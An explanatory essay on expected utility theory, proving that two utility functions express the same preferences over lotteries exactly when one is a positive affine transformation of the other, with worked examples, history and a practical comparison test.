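# When two utility functions express the same preferences: expected utility and positive affine transformations

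## What a utility function records and how two of them can agree

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent (a person, firm or machine) prefers. Together with the probabilities of the outcomes, these numbers determine which of several risky options the agent would choose. But the numbers are partly arbitrary, like those on a thermometer, so they can change while the agent's preferences stay the same.

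An agent assigns utilities of 0, 40, 70 and 100 to four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D. Its utilities later change to −3, 5, 11 and 17. A's utility is now negative, and the gap between the best and worst outcomes has shrunk from 100 to 20. Have the agent's preferences changed?

### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is one way things may turn out, including everything the agent cares about. "Arriving at work late" is an incomplete description of an outcome for someone who also minds getting wet on the way.

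A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. Taking the train to work is a lottery for a commuter who knows how often the trains run late. Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that a probability counts as known if the person finds it suitable to act as if she knew it. For example, a patient who learns that surgeons have performed an operation on a million people like her, with a 99% success rate, can reasonably treat it as a lottery with a 99% chance of success. A sure outcome is also a lottery, in which that outcome has a probability of 1.

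The agent's preference relation is its ranking of lotteries: for any two of them, which one it prefers, or that it is indifferent. To connect the ranking with numbers, take a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

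A utility function u represents an agent's preferences over lotteries if the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

On the old numbers, a fair coin toss between A and D had an expected utility of ½·0 + ½·100 = 50. The agent therefore preferred the toss to getting B for sure, at 40, and preferred getting C for sure, at 70, to the toss. On the new numbers, the toss has an expected utility of 7, which still lies between B at 5 and C at 11, so these preferences are unchanged. But there are infinitely many lotteries over the four outcomes, so we can't check them all one at a time.

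### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences have a representation of this kind. They published the result in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added the proof in the 1947 edition. Later writers usually present the conditions it requires as four axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People can usually compare two pension plans in this way. Stefánsson finds the axiom less compelling for options as different as curing cancer and eradicating poverty, and the game theorist Robert Aumann doubted in 1962 that being rational requires comparing hypothetical gambles that a person will never face.

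Transitivity means that if you like tea at least as well as coffee, and coffee at least as well as milk, then you like tea at least as well as milk. Few people dispute it. The usual defence is the "money pump" argument. A person who preferred tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea would pay a little for each swap to a drink she preferred, and after three swaps she would have her original drink and less money.

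Continuity requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some probability at which it is indifferent between getting Y for sure and a gamble that gives X with that probability and Z otherwise. Many people object that no chance of winning £10 could make up for any risk of death. Stefánsson replies that the same people would presumably cross the street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, even though crossing carries a very small risk of death.

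Independence is the most contested of the four. Suppose you prefer a weekend in Rome to a weekend in Athens. One raffle ticket gives you a 10% chance of the Rome weekend, another gives you a 10% chance of the Athens weekend, and both otherwise pay the same book token. Independence requires you to prefer the Rome ticket, since the book token is common to both and should not affect the comparison. More generally, an agent prefers L to M exactly when it prefers a mixture of L with some third lottery to the same mixture of M with that third lottery. The economist Maurice Allais found choices in which many people break this rule, and some philosophers think it is reasonable to do so.

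Stefánsson lists a further axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries, under which only the final probabilities matter. A bet that pays £5,000 if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row is then as good as one that pays £5,000 for drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of eight, because the chance of winning is one in eight either way. The definition of a lottery above already includes this axiom. It is a substantive assumption, because it rules out agents who enjoy or dislike gambling for its own sake.

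Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet these conditions has a utility function that represents them. In this theory, D has a higher utility than C (100 rather than 70) because the agent prefers D, not the other way round. Stefánsson writes only that such preferences "can be represented as" maximising expected utility, because the theory does not claim that utility corresponds to anything the agent would recognise in itself. A person can satisfy the axioms without ever doing a sum, and a utility of 100 does not mean a large amount of pleasure.

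Some philosophers find this reading too thin, and they have a point. We often want to explain a choice by what the person valued, and redescribing the choice doesn't explain it. But the thin reading is enough to decide whether two utility functions express the same preferences over lotteries.

### Same order and same scale

Two utility functions have ordinal sameness if they rank all sure outcomes in the same order, and cardinal sameness if they rank all lotteries in the same order. Since sure outcomes are simple lotteries, cardinal sameness implies ordinal sameness, but not the reverse. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a drinker who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit this order, and so do 100, 0 and −8. On the first set of numbers, a coin toss between tea and milk has an expected utility of 2, the same as coffee, so the drinker is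 indifferent between the toss and coffee. On the second set, the toss has an expected utility of 46 against 0 for coffee, so the drinker prefers the toss. The two functions therefore rank the drinks in the same order but do not rank all lotteries over them in the same order.

Two utility functions are cardinally the same exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other, as the next section proves. This means that if one function is u, the other is a·u + b, where a is greater than zero and both a and b are the same for every outcome. The number b moves the zero point, and a changes the size of the unit.

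Temperature works the same way. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so 10°C is 50°F and 20°C is 68°F. The second number is twice the first only in Celsius, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. The conversion does preserve comparisons of differences. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and both steps are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. A scale on which only the zero and the unit are a matter of convention is called an interval scale. Length has a natural zero, so only its unit is a matter of convention, and an arm that is four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches.

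Utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is measured on an interval scale, so the ratios between gaps in utility are meaningful, but the ratios between utilities and their signs are not. The gap between A and B is 40 and the gap between B and C is 30, a ratio of four to three, and every expected utility representation of the same preferences has that ratio. Utilities of 40 for B and 100 for D do not mean that the agent wants D two and a half times as much as B. Zero marks no natural point between good and bad, so a utility of −3 for A would not mean that the agent would rather do without A.

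The phrase "by expected utility" matters there because other formulas can give the same ranking. For example, one could raise the number e to the power of each lottery's expected utility. This would preserve the ranking, because a higher expected utility still gives a higher result, but a lottery's number would no longer be the average of its outcomes' numbers. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, therefore call von Neumann–Morgenstern utility "relatively" cardinal, meaning that only its zero and unit are free so long as one keeps to the averaging format. In their view, many of the economists who argued about the theory after the war missed this point entirely.

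### How economists gave up measurable utility and recovered it

Those economists had been taught that utility is only a ranking. Their predecessors had derived the laws of demand from the assumption that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, which makes sense only if amounts of utility are meaningful. In the first decades of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and his followers, including John Hicks, showed that the theory of demand needs only a consumer's ranking of baskets of goods.

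Baccelli and Mongin separate this doctrine, ordinalism, into three claims that people usually treat as one: utility functions only represent preferences, preferences only put options in order, and choices only inform an observer about that order. The separation is useful because one can accept the first claim and still hold that there is more to preferences than an order.

Pareto came close to the modern notion of cardinal utility. In 1909 he remarked that a consumer might know whether moving from one basket to another pleases him more than moving from a third to a fourth, but he set the thought aside as too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took up the idea in 1934, but his proof was faulty, and the mathematician Franz Alt soon supplied proper axioms. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) dates the notion's arrival to between 1909 and 1944, in the middle of the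 ordinal revolution, contrary to earlier accounts.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to measure utility. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had seen in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order of a person's preferences, but economists took little notice. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit. We offer her a choice between a banana for sure and a lottery between an apple and a citrus fruit, and vary the chance of the apple until she is indifferent. If she needs a 75% chance, then bananas lie three quarters of the way up her utility scale from citrus fruit to apples. Someone else who ranks the fruits in the same order might need only a 30% chance, which would put bananas 30% of the way up her scale.

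Milton Friedman, Leonard Savage and Jacob Marschak were early supporters of expected utility theory, while Paul Samuelson was at first a severe critic (Moscati 2016, *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*). The theory dominated the economics of individual choice under risk for about four decades from the early 1950s.

What exactly had it measured? Suppose a person prefers a coin toss between w and z to a coin toss between x and y. Then ½u(w) + ½u(z) is greater than ½u(x) + ½u(y), and shuffling the terms gives

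u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z)

These differences in utility reflect the person's risk attitude, that is, how her choices respond to the spread of possible results, compared with getting their average for sure. They don't show that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z, although many participants in the post-war debate read them that way. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected to that reading in 1957, and Baccelli and Mongin think the objection decisive. The axioms from which u comes are about the ranking of lotteries, not how strongly anyone wants anything, and rearranging an inequality cannot add that information.

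At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais argued that people have a strength-of-preference function, whose differences record how much more they want one sure outcome than another, and that one can measure it without lotteries. According to Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, the defenders of expected utility gave two incompatible answers. Savage denied that such a function exists or that anyone could measure it in practice. Luce and Raiffa allowed that it might exist, but saw no reason why it should coincide with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Bouyssou and Vansnick also suggest a source of the confusion. Economists were used to assuming both that each further franc adds less satisfaction and that people avoid risk, and both assumptions give a curve of the same shape.

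If Savage's doubt were right, there would be nothing for utility to agree or disagree with. The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought that choices could supply the missing measurement. In a 1955 paper, he and Muriel Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a floor waxer. She may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she prefers the first trade, the waffle iron is a bigger improvement on the toaster, for her, than the blender is on the waxer. One could also ask how much she would pay for each trade. Neither method uses probabilities.

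Both versions of the scheme have difficulties. The payment version works only if the worth of money to her does not depend on which appliances she has, and the trading version becomes awkward when both trades are for the worse, since nobody would make either voluntarily. Baccelli and Mongin reply that laboratory choices between lotteries are no less artificial, and that one can always reverse a pair of bad trades and ask about the good ones. They cautiously defend the idea that choices can reveal differences in preference, but only for riskless choices of this kind. Suppes never ran the riskless experiment. He did run one with chance events, but the results were inconclusive. He had trouble even finding a fair chance event, because his subjects seemed to favour heads over tails or odd numbers over even, until he and his colleagues engraved a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ.

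If a strength-of-preference function exists alongside the utility function, the two can differ. Bouyssou and Vansnick describe a choice between 500,000 francs for sure and an even chance of 1,500,000 francs or nothing. The gamble is worth 750,000 francs on average, but they say they would take the sure money. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and receiving 1,500,000 francs has utility 1, their choice puts the utility of 500,000 francs above one half. Perhaps the first half million matters more to them than the second or third, or perhaps each matters equally and they dislike the risk. The utility function has the same shape in either case. If they later came to prefer the gamble, the utility of 500,000 francs would fall below one half, but it would be unclear whether they valued money differently or had become more willing to take risks.

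When an agent's utilities change, for example from 0, 40, 70 and 100 to −3, 5, 11 and 17, two questions arise. The first is which changes in the numbers leave every preference between lotteries the same. The second is whether the agent has different values when its preferences between lotteries do change, but only because its attitude to risk has changed.

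## Why expected utility leaves only the zero point and the unit free

A change in utilities preserves every preference between lotteries if and only if it is a positive affine transformation. The agent whose utilities for A, B, C and D went from 0, 40, 70 and 100 to −3, 5, 11 and 17 therefore has the same preferences as before, because each new utility is 0.2 times the old one, minus 3.

One line of algebra is enough to show that positive affine transformations preserve all preferences. The proof that no other change does so is longer because it has to rule out infinitely many other ways to alter the numbers.

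### Moving the zero and resizing the unit

Take a lottery L that gives outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and replace u by a·u + b. The new expected utility of L is

p₁·(a·u(x₁) + b) + … + pₙ·(a·u(xₙ) + b) = a·EU(L) + b·(p₁ + … + pₙ) = a·EU(L) + b

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. If L had a higher expected utility than M before the change, it still does, since multiplying both by the same positive number and then adding the same b to both keeps their order. A coin toss between A and D had an expected utility of 50 before the change, so it now has 0.2·50 − 3 = 7.

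Both a and b must be the same for every outcome. If we add 10 to the utility of D alone, a lottery's expected utility rises by 10 times its chance of D, so some lotteries gain more than others. The agent originally preferred B, with a utility of 40, to a lottery with a 38% chance of D and a 62% chance of A, which had an expected utility of 38. Raising D to 110 raises that lottery to 41.8, which ranks the lottery above B even though the four outcomes are still in the same order.

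### Placing an outcome between two others

For the other direction, we can infer utilities from preferences, as we did with the apples, bananas and citrus fruit. Suppose a lottery gives D with probability p and A otherwise. The agent prefers B to the lottery at p = 0 and the lottery to B at p = 1. At p = 0.4 it is indifferent, because the lottery's expected utility is 0.4·100 + 0.6·0 = 40, the same as B's utility. We call 0.4 the indifference probability of B.

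The axioms guarantee exactly one such probability. *Expected Utility* (Denti 2015), a set of notes for a microeconomics course at MIT, shows this in two steps. One set contains every p at which the lottery is at least as good as B, and the other contains every p at which B is at least as good as the lottery. Completeness means that every p between 0 and 1 belongs to at least one of these sets, and continuity means that each set includes its boundary points. Two such sets cannot cover an unbroken interval without overlapping, and the agent is indifferent at any p in the overlap.

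There cannot be two such values, because the agent always prefers a higher chance of D. For example, suppose one lottery gives a 60% chance of D and another gives a 30% chance, with A as the alternative in both. The 30% lottery is the same as tossing a fair coin and getting the 60% lottery on heads and A on tails. The agent prefers the 60% lottery to A, so independence implies that replacing half of that lottery with A makes it worse.

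This is also how one proves that a utility function exists. We give A a utility of 0 and D a utility of 1, and let every other outcome's utility be its indifference probability, so B gets 0.4 and C gets 0.7. Consider a coin toss between B and C. Independence lets us replace B with a 40% chance of D and C with a 70% chance of D, with A otherwise. The toss is then as good as a ½·0.4 + ½·0.7 = 55% chance of D, and 0.55 is also its expected utility. We can turn any lottery over the four outcomes into a chance of D the same way, and the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the higher chance. So the two probabilities, 0.4 and 0.7, together with the agent's preference for D over A, determine all its preferences over infinitely many lotteries.

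### The proof that nothing else is free

Suppose the expected values of two utility functions, u and v, each represent the same agent's preferences. We want to show that v is a positive affine transformation of u. The argument comes from Denti (2015), *Expected Utility*, a second set of notes with the same title for the same course.

Choose two outcomes, x and y, such that the agent prefers x to y. Let z be any third outcome that is no better than x and no worse than y. Because u(z) lies between u(y) and u(x), there is some p for which

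u(z) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y)

The right-hand side is the expected utility of a lottery that gives x with probability p and y otherwise. Since u represents the agent's preferences, the agent is indifferent between z and this lottery. But v represents the same preferences, so it must also assign the same value to both:

v(z) = p·v(x) + (1 − p)·v(y)

Solving the first equation gives p = (u(z) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)). Putting this into the second and collecting terms gives v(z) = a·u(z) + b, where

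a = (v(x) − v(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)) and b = v(y) − a·u(y)

Neither formula contains z, so a and b are the same for every outcome. Since the agent prefers x to y, both functions give x the higher number, so a is positive.

For the agent in the example, let x be D and y be A. Then a = (17 − (−3)) / (100 − 0) = 0.2 and b = −3 − 0.2·0 = −3. The agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 40% chance of D and a 60% chance of A, so B's utility is 40% of the way from A's to D's on every admissible scale. That is 40 on the old scale and −3 + 0.4·20 = 5 on the new one. A function that kept the new utilities of A and D but assigned 6 to B would represent different preferences.

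What if z lies outside the range between x and y? Denti leaves these cases to the reader, but they need only a small change. When z is better than x, we can't write z as a lottery between x and y, but we can write x as a lottery between z and y. If the agent is indifferent between x and getting z with probability p and y otherwise, then

u(z) = u(y) + (u(x) − u(y)) / p

and the same equation holds for v. For example, let the fixed outcomes be B and A, and let z be D. B is as good as a 40% chance of D, so D must be 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as far above A as B is. On the old scale B is 40 above A, which puts D at 100. On the new scale B is 8 above A, which puts D at −3 + 20 = 17.

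When z is worse than y, it is y that we write as a lottery, this time between x and z. If the agent is indifferent between y and getting x with probability p and z otherwise, then

u(z) = u(y) − (p / (1 − p))·(u(x) − u(y))

and again v satisfies the same equation. With D and B as the fixed outcomes and A as z, p is still 0.4, so A lies two thirds as far below B as D lies above it. That puts A at 40 − 40 = 0 on the old scale and at 5 − 8 = −3 on the new one. In both cases, substituting into the formulas for a and b gives v(z) = a·u(z) + b once more.

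With finitely many outcomes, we could avoid these extra cases by choosing the best and worst as x and y. But there isn't always a best outcome. If the outcomes are sums of money with no upper limit, for example, there will always be something better than x.

### Representing preferences and representing them by an expectation

The uniqueness proof starts with two utility functions, u and v, whose expectations represent the same preferences. It relies on the value of a lottery being the average of the values of its outcomes under both functions. Continuity and independence ensure that at least one such function exists, but the proof itself does not use them. Denti distinguishes this averaging property, which he calls linearity, from representation. A function on lotteries represents a preference relation if it gives higher numbers to preferred lotteries. It is linear (mathematicians would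 say "affine", as he notes) if the number it gives to a mixture of two lotteries is the weighted average of the numbers it gives to each. Uniqueness holds only among functions that have both properties.

The exponential of expected utility ranks lotteries in the same order as expected utility, but a lottery's score is not generally the average of its outcomes' scores. Dividing the old utilities by 100 gives A, B, C and D utilities of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. If each lottery's score is e raised to the power of its expected utility, the sure outcomes score about 1, 1.49, 2.01 and 2.72. The agent is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 40% chance of D and a 60% chance of A, and both still score about 1.49. But the average of the outcomes' scores in that lottery is 0.4·2.72 + 0.6·1, or about 1.69. The step in the proof from indifference to an average therefore fails, and B's score is only 29%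 of the way from A's to D's, instead of 40%.

An agent that treated these scores as utilities and averaged them would value B at 1.49 and the 40% chance of D at 1.69, so it would prefer the lottery, whereas the original agent is indifferent. The four scores are the same whether we apply the exponential before or after averaging, but only applying it after preserves the original preferences. So a list of numbers for sure outcomes doesn't determine an agent's preferences over lotteries until we know how the agent combines the numbers with probabilities.

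### Two outcomes, and multipliers that are not positive

If there are only two outcomes and the agent prefers D to A, lotteries differ only in their chance of D. Any function that assigns D a higher utility than A ranks them by that chance. Utilities of 0 and 1 therefore express the same preferences as −8 and 1,000, with a = 1,008 and b = −8. Ordinally equivalent functions are also cardinally equivalent in this case because there is no intermediate outcome whose relative position could differ. Two functions can be ordinally but not cardinally equivalent only when the agent ranks at least three outcomes at three different levels.

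If a is zero, every outcome and every lottery gets the utility b. The new function then expresses indifference between all of them, however strong the original preferences were.

If a is negative, every strict preference reverses, but every indifference stays the same. Multiplying the old utilities by −1 gives 0, −40, −70 and −100, so the agent now likes A best and D least. It used to prefer a coin toss between A and D to getting B, and now it prefers B. But it is still indifferent between B and a 40% chance of D and otherwise A, since both have an expected utility of −40. We therefore cannot use indifference probabilities alone to distinguish an agent from one with exactly opposite preferences. We also need to know at least one strict preference, which is why the proof begins with an x that is better than y.

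An agent that is indifferent between everything has no such x. Both u and v are then constant, and Denti takes a = 1 and lets b be the difference between the two constants. If u is 5 everywhere and v is 12 everywhere, this gives a = 1 and b = 7, but other values also work, such as a = 2 and b = 2. For any other agent, only one pair of values for a and b works.

### Why one preference relation cannot merely follow another

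So far, the two functions have had to rank all lotteries the same way. Could an agent instead stop caring about one distinction without ever going against its old preferences?

Denti calls one preference relation a follower of another, the leader, if it ranks one lottery at least as high as a second whenever the leader does. The follower may be indifferent where the leader has a strict preference, but it may not have the opposite preference. He offers as a curiosity the result that if both relations satisfy the axioms, the follower is either identical to the leader or indifferent between all lotteries.

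The example shows how the proof works. Suppose that the leader has the old preferences over A, B, C and D, and that the follower differs only in being indifferent between A and B. The leader is indifferent between B and a 40% chance of D with A otherwise. Each of these is at least as good as the other for the leader, so the same is true for the follower, which must be indifferent between them too. Now set the follower's utility for A at 0. Its utility for B is also 0, and so

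0 = 0.4·u(D) + 0.6·0

which makes its utility for D zero as well. C lies between A and D in the leader's ranking, so the follower cannot put it above or below both of them, and C gets 0 too. Erasing one distinction has erased them all.

The general proof works the same way. If the two relations differ, there is some x that the leader prefers to y while the follower is indifferent. The follower is then also indifferent between x, y and any outcome or lottery that the leader ranks between them. If z is better than x, the leader is indifferent between x and some lottery that gives z or y. The follower shares this indifference, and the equation above, with z in place of D, shows that z is no better than y for the follower. The argument for a z that is worse than y is similar.

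The agent originally prefers B to a lottery that gives D with probability 30% and A otherwise, because 40 is more than 30. If we lower B to 0 and leave the other utilities at 0, 70 and 100, the lottery is still worth 30, so the agent now prefers the lottery. More generally, if an expected utility maximiser's preferences change and it still cares about something, it must rank some pair of lotteries in an order that its old preferences ruled out. The change cannot consist only of new indifferences, which makes it easier to detect in principle, though finding the right pair of lotteries may take some work.

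### Mixture spaces

Each step of the uniqueness proof mixes two things and averages their values, so the proof doesn't depend on what the things are. In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor published a version of the theorem based on mixing alone. According to Denti, they wanted to state the continuity axiom without assuming anything about which lotteries are close to one another.

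They replaced the set of lotteries with a mixture space, which is any set with an operation that combines two members in given proportions and obeys three rules. Mixing x and y with all the weight on x gives x. Mixing 30% x with 70% y is the same as mixing 70% y with 30% x. Mixing a half-x, half-y mixture equally with y gives a mixture that is one quarter x and three quarters y.

Herstein and Milnor also used a weaker independence axiom, which requires only that an agent indifferent between x and z is also indifferent between a 50-50 mixture of x with y and a 50-50 mixture of z with y. Denti points out that this makes it much harder to prove that a utility function exists. The uniqueness result stays the same. Qin and Shubik (2015) describe the function as unique "up to an order-preserving linear transformation", meaning a positive affine one.

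Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, found that mixture spaces can be very unlike sets of lotteries. One of his examples has just three members: any genuine mixture of x and y is y, any mixture of y and z is z, and any mixture of z and x is x. The theorem still applies, but its extra generality isn't useful here. A function that gives a mixture the average of its parts' values must give x and y the same number, since their mixture is y, and likewise for the other pairs. An agent that satisfied the axioms would therefore have to be indifferent between all three.

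He also noticed that the rules for mixture spaces allow two compound lotteries, whose prizes can themselves be lotteries, to be distinct even if they give the same final probabilities. Suppose one lottery gives $3 with probability ¼ and otherwise a second lottery, which pays $1 with probability ⅓ and $2 with probability ⅔. Another has the same form, but with the $1 and $3 prizes swapped. Both give a ¼ chance of $1, a ½ chance of $2 and a ¼ chance of $3. Usually one assumes from the start that they are the same lottery, but the theorem does not need the full assumption that only final probabilities matter. An agent that satisfies the other axioms will still be indifferent between them, because they have the same expected utility.

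Mongin saw no significant gain in content. He thought it odd to work in a framework that can simplify some elaborate compound lotteries but cannot even define a simple lottery with three different prizes. He recommended either adding rules that restore the ordinary notion of a lottery or assuming it directly. His advice seems right for determining when two utility functions express the same preferences, since the answer is the same in either framework.

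### Proofs checked by computer

There was never much doubt about the theorem, which is old and has a short proof, but several people have written it out for proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal argument. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, used one called Isabelle to prove that the axioms hold exactly when a utility function exists. They also proved that multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves it valid, which is part of the easy direction, but their list of results does not include the converse.

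Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proved the uniqueness theorem in Lean, another proof assistant. Li assumes a finite set of outcomes, fixes the ones with the highest and lowest utility so that every other outcome falls between them, and then argues much as Denti does. A short summary in the main text attributes the key step to lotteries that give one outcome for sure, but the full proof uses mixtures of the best and worst outcomes. The mixtures are necessary because comparing sure outcomes reveals only their order.

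*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) used Lean to formalize a related theorem, about utilities that are sums of separate parts. It too proves uniqueness up to affine transformations, and the formalization exposed a false version of the uniqueness condition.

A proof assistant checks whether a conclusion follows from the formal definitions, but not whether those definitions capture what their author meant. In a later part of the paper about learning a reward function from people's choices, Li defines completeness as the condition that if an agent finds p at least as good as q, then it also finds q at least as good as p. Any agent that prefers one lottery to another violates this condition. The uniqueness proof doesn't use this definition, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

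The program also doesn't check the surrounding prose. After stating the uniqueness theorem, Li comments that it fits the understanding of utility as "an ordinal concept that captures preference rankings". This is a mistake if Li means rankings of sure outcomes. An ordinal utility function could be stretched in any way that kept the outcomes in order, whereas the theorem allows only a new zero and a new unit. In the preceding sentence, Li correctly remarks that the relative distances between utilities are not arbitrary.

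An arithmetic error in one of the paper's examples shows why the difference matters. A traveller has utilities of 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for a remote village. Li multiplies by 4, adds 1, and gives the results as 5, 3.5 and 1, but Rome should be 4·0.7 + 1 = 3.8. The order of the three places is the same either way, so the error wouldn't matter if utility were only ordinal. But on the original numbers, the traveller prefers Rome to a lottery with a 65% chance of Paris and a 35% chance of the village, because 0.7 is more than 0.65. With Rome at 3.5, the lottery is worth 0.65·5 + 0.35·1 = 3.6, so the traveller prefers it to Rome.

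## How to test whether two utility functions express the same preferences

In expected utility theory, preferences determine everything about a utility function except its zero point and unit. To compare two functions, we can therefore give both the same zero and unit and check whether their other values match. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the outcomes, and check that both functions assign a number to every one of them.
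2. Choose two reference outcomes that both functions rank in the same order, with one strictly better than the other.
3. Rescale each function so that the worse reference outcome gets 0 and the better one gets 1. To do this, subtract the worse one's utility from every number, then divide by the gap between the two.
4. Compare the rescaled numbers. If they match for every outcome, the functions express the same preferences over lotteries. A mismatch at even one outcome means that the functions express different preferences.

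Let u be the agent's old utilities for A, B, C and D, and v its new ones. For contrast, let w be a third function that assigns them utilities of 0, 70, 80 and 100. We use A and D as the reference outcomes. Under v, B's utility is 5 − (−3) = 8 above A's, and D's is 20 above A's, so B's rescaled utility is 8/20 = 0.4.

| Outcome | u | v | w | u rescaled | v rescaled | w rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
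| A | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 70 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 70 | 11 | 80 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 100 | 17 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rescaled values of u and v match for every outcome because v = 0.2·u − 3. The function w ranks the outcomes in the same order as u, but its rescaled values differ from u's at both B and C. For an outcome between the two references, the rescaled value is its indifference probability, so an agent with utilities w would need a 70% chance of D to give up B, while an agent with utilities u would need only 40%.

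Step 2 requires both functions to rank the outcomes in the same order because multiplying u by −1 reverses every preference but leaves both the rescaled numbers and the indifference probabilities unchanged. If the functions rank any two outcomes differently, they express different preferences and we can stop there. If both functions are constant, they express the same preferences and no rescaling is necessary.

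### Finding a choice that separates two functions

A choice between B for sure and a gamble with a 55% chance of D and a 45% chance of A separates u from w. The gamble's expected utility is 55 under both functions, but B's utility is 40 under u and 70 under w, so an agent with utilities u takes the gamble and an agent with utilities w takes B. Under v, the gamble's expected utility is 8 and B's utility is 5, so an agent with those utilities also takes the gamble. Any chance of D between 40% and 70% would also have separated u from w.

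If two functions put the outcomes in the same order but neither is a positive affine transformation of the other, there is a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble that they rank differently. To find one, we take any two outcomes x and y, where x is better, and rescale both functions so that x gets 1 and y gets 0. Some other outcome z must then get a different number from each function, since otherwise the functions would be positive affine transformations of each other. If z ranks between x and y, each number is the chance of x at which a gamble between x and y has the same expected utility as z under that function. We then offer z for sure or a gamble whose chance of x is strictly between the two numbers, and the two functions rank these options differently.

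If z is better than x, we offer a choice between x for sure and a gamble between z and y. For example, if z's rescaled numbers are 2 and 4, then x is as good as a one-half chance of z under the first function and a one-quarter chance under the second, so the two agents choose differently when the chance of z is 40%. If z is worse than y, we offer a choice between y for sure and a gamble between x and z. If z's rescaled numbers are −1 and −3, then y is as good as a one-half chance of x under the first function and a three-quarters chance under the second, so the agents choose differently when the chance of x is 60%.

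So we never need a complicated lottery to expose a difference. If the functions rank two sure outcomes differently, those two are enough; otherwise, we need only three. In either case, the two agents strictly prefer different options.

Finding the right gamble takes more work if we can see an agent's choices but not its utilities. One method is to start with a 50% chance of D and raise or lower it after each answer, halving the remaining range each time. Seven questions locate an indifference probability to within one percentage point if the agent answers consistently. A fixed list of questions can miss small differences. If w gave B a utility of 45 instead of 70, an experimenter who offered only 25%, 50% and 75% chances of D would see both agents make the same choices about B.

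### The outcome that is missing from the list

*Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, a post on an online forum, gives an example in which the test seems to fail. Someone assigns a utility of 3 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. She prefers a 50% chance of chocolate to certain vanilla, because half of 8 is 4, which is more than 3. Adding 4 to both utilities should not change her preference. But vanilla now has a utility of 7 and chocolate 12, and half of 12 is only 6, so she now seems to prefer vanilla.

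The mistake is in the other half of the gamble, where she gets neither flavour. This third outcome had an unstated utility of 0, which also has to rise by 4. The gamble is then worth ½·12 + ½·4 = 8, which is still more than 7.

With "neither" and chocolate as the reference outcomes, vanilla's rescaled utility is originally 3/8, or 0.375. If we add 4 to all three utilities, it is still 0.375. If we add 4 only to chocolate and vanilla, it rises to 7/12, or about 0.58. The puzzle's 50% gamble lies between 0.375 and 0.58, so it is one of the gambles that the two functions rank differently against vanilla. People often set "nothing happens" at 0, and an outcome with a utility of 0 is easy to forget because it adds nothing to an expected utility.

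One reply to the post recommends always comparing three outcomes using a ratio of utility differences. Here the gap from neither to chocolate is 8/3 times the gap from neither to vanilla, both before and after the change. The reply interprets this as meaning that going from nothing to chocolate is 8/3 times "as good" as going from nothing to vanilla. The ratio is sound, but choices between gambles can't support that interpretation, as Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957. The ratio means that she would swap vanilla for any chance of chocolate above 3/8, or 37.5%.

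### Utility functions for money

There are too many possible amounts of money to compare two utility functions at each one. If the functions are smooth, we can compare how sharply they curve instead.

Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related the curve of a utility function to the risk premium, which is the amount an agent would give up to avoid a gamble. Suppose an agent has wealth x and faces a gamble z that adds or subtracts money but averages zero. Its risk premium π is the amount that satisfies

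u(x − π) = E[u(x + z)]

where E stands for the average over the gamble's possible results. Write u′ for the slope of the utility function and u″ for the rate at which the slope changes. For a small gamble with variance σ², the left side is approximately u(x) − π·u′(x), and the right side is approximately u(x) + ½σ²·u″(x). The right side has no term in u′ because the gains and losses average out. Setting the two equal gives

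π ≈ ½σ²·(−u″(x)/u′(x))

Economists call −u″/u′ the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion. If we replace u by a·u + b, the slope u′ becomes a·u′ and its rate of change u″ becomes a·u″. The constant b disappears when we differentiate, and a cancels when we divide, so the coefficient stays the same.

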